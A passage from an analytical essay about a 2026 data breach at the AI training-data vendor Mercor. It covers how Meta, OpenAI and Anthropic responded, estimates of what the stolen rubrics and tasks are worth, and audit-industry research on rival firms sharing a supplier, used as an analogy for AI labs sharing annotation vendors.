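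Meta reacted most strongly to the Mercor breach. Two sources told Wired that Meta had indefinitely paused all its work with the company, in an article AI News reposted as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). That work had included Chordus, the project on checking answers against several sources. Other major labs were reconsidering their relations with the company, and Anthropic opened an investigation.

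OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. A spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's user data. That statement did not settle whether the thieves had rubrics, golden outputs or project instructions, and OpenAI was still reviewing what had happened to its proprietary data.

A lab can't recover stolen files by leaving the vendor. A pause only keeps new material out of systems that may still be insecure, so Meta's pause is better evidence of how much it trusted Mercor than of how valuable the lost material was. OpenAI may have stayed because little had leaked, because it believed Mercor had fixed the problem, or because it couldn't easily do without Mercor's experts.

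Meta depended less on Mercor than OpenAI did, so it had less to lose by pausing their work together, whatever each lab thought the thieves had taken. Meta owned nearly half of Scale and could send work there, even if some of its researchers thought the quality was worse. OpenAI had been moving work from Scale to newer vendors, including Mercor, since before Meta's deal with Scale. Price may also have mattered, since Mercor had already cut pay on its Meta work the previous November.

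The pause lasted, and Dina wrote in July that the breach had cost Mercor its business with Meta. By then some of Meta's own engineers were labelling data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes a unit of 6,500 people in open revolt over these assignments, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

Labs can protect their data better by using their own staff, as Mercor's chief executive, Foody, had told Reuters in 2025. But Meta may have used its engineers for a different reason, since good engineers can also judge code better than most contractors. The arrangement still carries a risk of leaks, because an engineer who quits over it could tell a competitor much more about Meta's models than a rater could.

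Mercor recovered quickly without Meta. It was valued at $10 billion at the time of the breach and $20 billion when it raised money in November. Investors probably wouldn't have paid that much if they had expected the other labs to follow Meta.

### What the stolen data might be worth

Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, put the loss at billions of dollars and called it a national security matter. Wired said it was unclear whether the data would help a competitor. The figures below give some sense of scale.

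| Comparison | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labour to write a set of 1,465 expert tasks like Surge's | About $730,000 |
| The thieves' reported asking price | $1 million |
| Mercor's payments to contractors in a day | More than $4 million |
| The same payments over a year | About $1.5 billion |
| All labs' spending on training data in 2025 | More than $10 billion |

The asking price equals about six hours of Mercor's payments to its contractors, but it is a poor measure of what the data is worth to a lab. The thieves could sell copies to several buyers, who would have had trouble checking the contents before paying. Most companies would refuse stolen files at any price, because using them could lead to lawsuits or prosecution. The price may also largely reflect the personal data, since criminals have long traded bank details and identity documents.

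Tan's figure is plausible as the cost of producing everything again. At the current rate, Mercor pays its contractors $2 billion in about 16 months. But the figure is much too high as an estimate of what one competitor would gain from stealing the data, because it would get most of the value from the first few thousand well-chosen tasks.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, made a more conditional argument than Tan. Much does depend on the buyer, since its model would learn little from tasks that are far too hard or too easy for it. A foreign lab that already trains on Claude's answers has a cheap substitute for much of the archive, though not for tasks in fields where Claude does badly.

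After a theft, the original client still has its data and can train on it. It loses part of its lead only if a competitor uses the copy well. If three competitors did, the client could lose more than any one of them gained, because it would face three better models instead of one.

Names that helped outsiders find a model as good at hacking as Mythos were useless for training, but they could have endangered national security in the wrong hands.

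### Rivals that share a supplier in other industries

Companies in other industries also worry about sharing a supplier with a rival. When two accounting firms merged in 1989 to form Ernst & Young, one audited Coca-Cola and the other PepsiCo. The merged firm dropped PepsiCo as a client, apparently at Coca-Cola's request. An auditor sees a client's costs, contracts and plans, much as an annotation vendor sees a lab's orders.

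Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice*, tested whether this worry is common. Rivals also have a good reason to share an auditor, because it knows their industry, so counting how often they do would not settle the question. Aobdia's dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, therefore used events that the clients had not chosen, including mergers between large auditors and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find a new auditor. Rivals were reluctant to use the same auditor, especially in concentrated industries. The dissertation also found evidence consistent with auditors passing some information from one client to another.

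Labs share vendors, even though Aobdia's result suggests they would avoid doing so in a field dominated by a handful of companies. One likely reason is that a lab can divide its work among 15 vendors and keep the most sensitive part for its own staff, whereas a company has to show its auditor all its accounts. Expert raters are also scarce, and a lab that insisted on its own vendor would have fewer of them to choose from.

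Separate teams within one supplier seem to reassure clients. Kang, Lennox and Pandey found in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* that rivals were less likely to share an audit partner, the person who leads an audit, when they thought leaks would do more harm. The same concern did not stop them from sharing an audit office. Companies that weren't worried about leaks could get lower fees and fewer accounting errors by sharing a partner. By analogy, Google might accept a vendor that also works for Meta but refuse to share a project manager. Wang had been responsible for every customer at Scale, so separate teams below him could not have kept Google's plans from him.

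Clients may learn more from each other through a shared audit office than they realize. Tian, Yan and Zuo found that companies with the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs did, even after accounting for similar technology, distance, common owners and shared directors. Because patents are public, the auditors may only have helped clients notice relevant published inventions, so the finding doesn't show that they gave away secrets.

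An annotation vendor could do the same without breaking a contract. Labs and academics publish far more training methods than any lab can try, so a vendor that has watched one client abandon side-by-side comparisons for rubrics could recommend a public paper on rubrics to another. The second client would save months of experiments without the vendor revealing anything confidential about the first.

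Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, found that companies gained significantly after hiring an auditor that a competitor had recently dismissed. Companies that change auditors may also be making other improvements, which would explain part of the gain. Still, the result gives labs a reason to care who hires their former vendors.

The law affects how much customers are willing to entrust to a supplier. Some American states let a court stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets. *Safeguarding proprietary information in the supply chain and relationship-specific investments* found that customers invested more in their dealings with a supplier after the supplier's home state adopted this rule. The effect was larger for customers at greater risk of losing secrets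 and for suppliers that were hard to replace. California, where Scale is based, has rejected the rule. Even under the rule, Google would have had to rely on Scale, Wang's employer, to ask a court to stop him from joining Meta, and Scale had agreed to the move.
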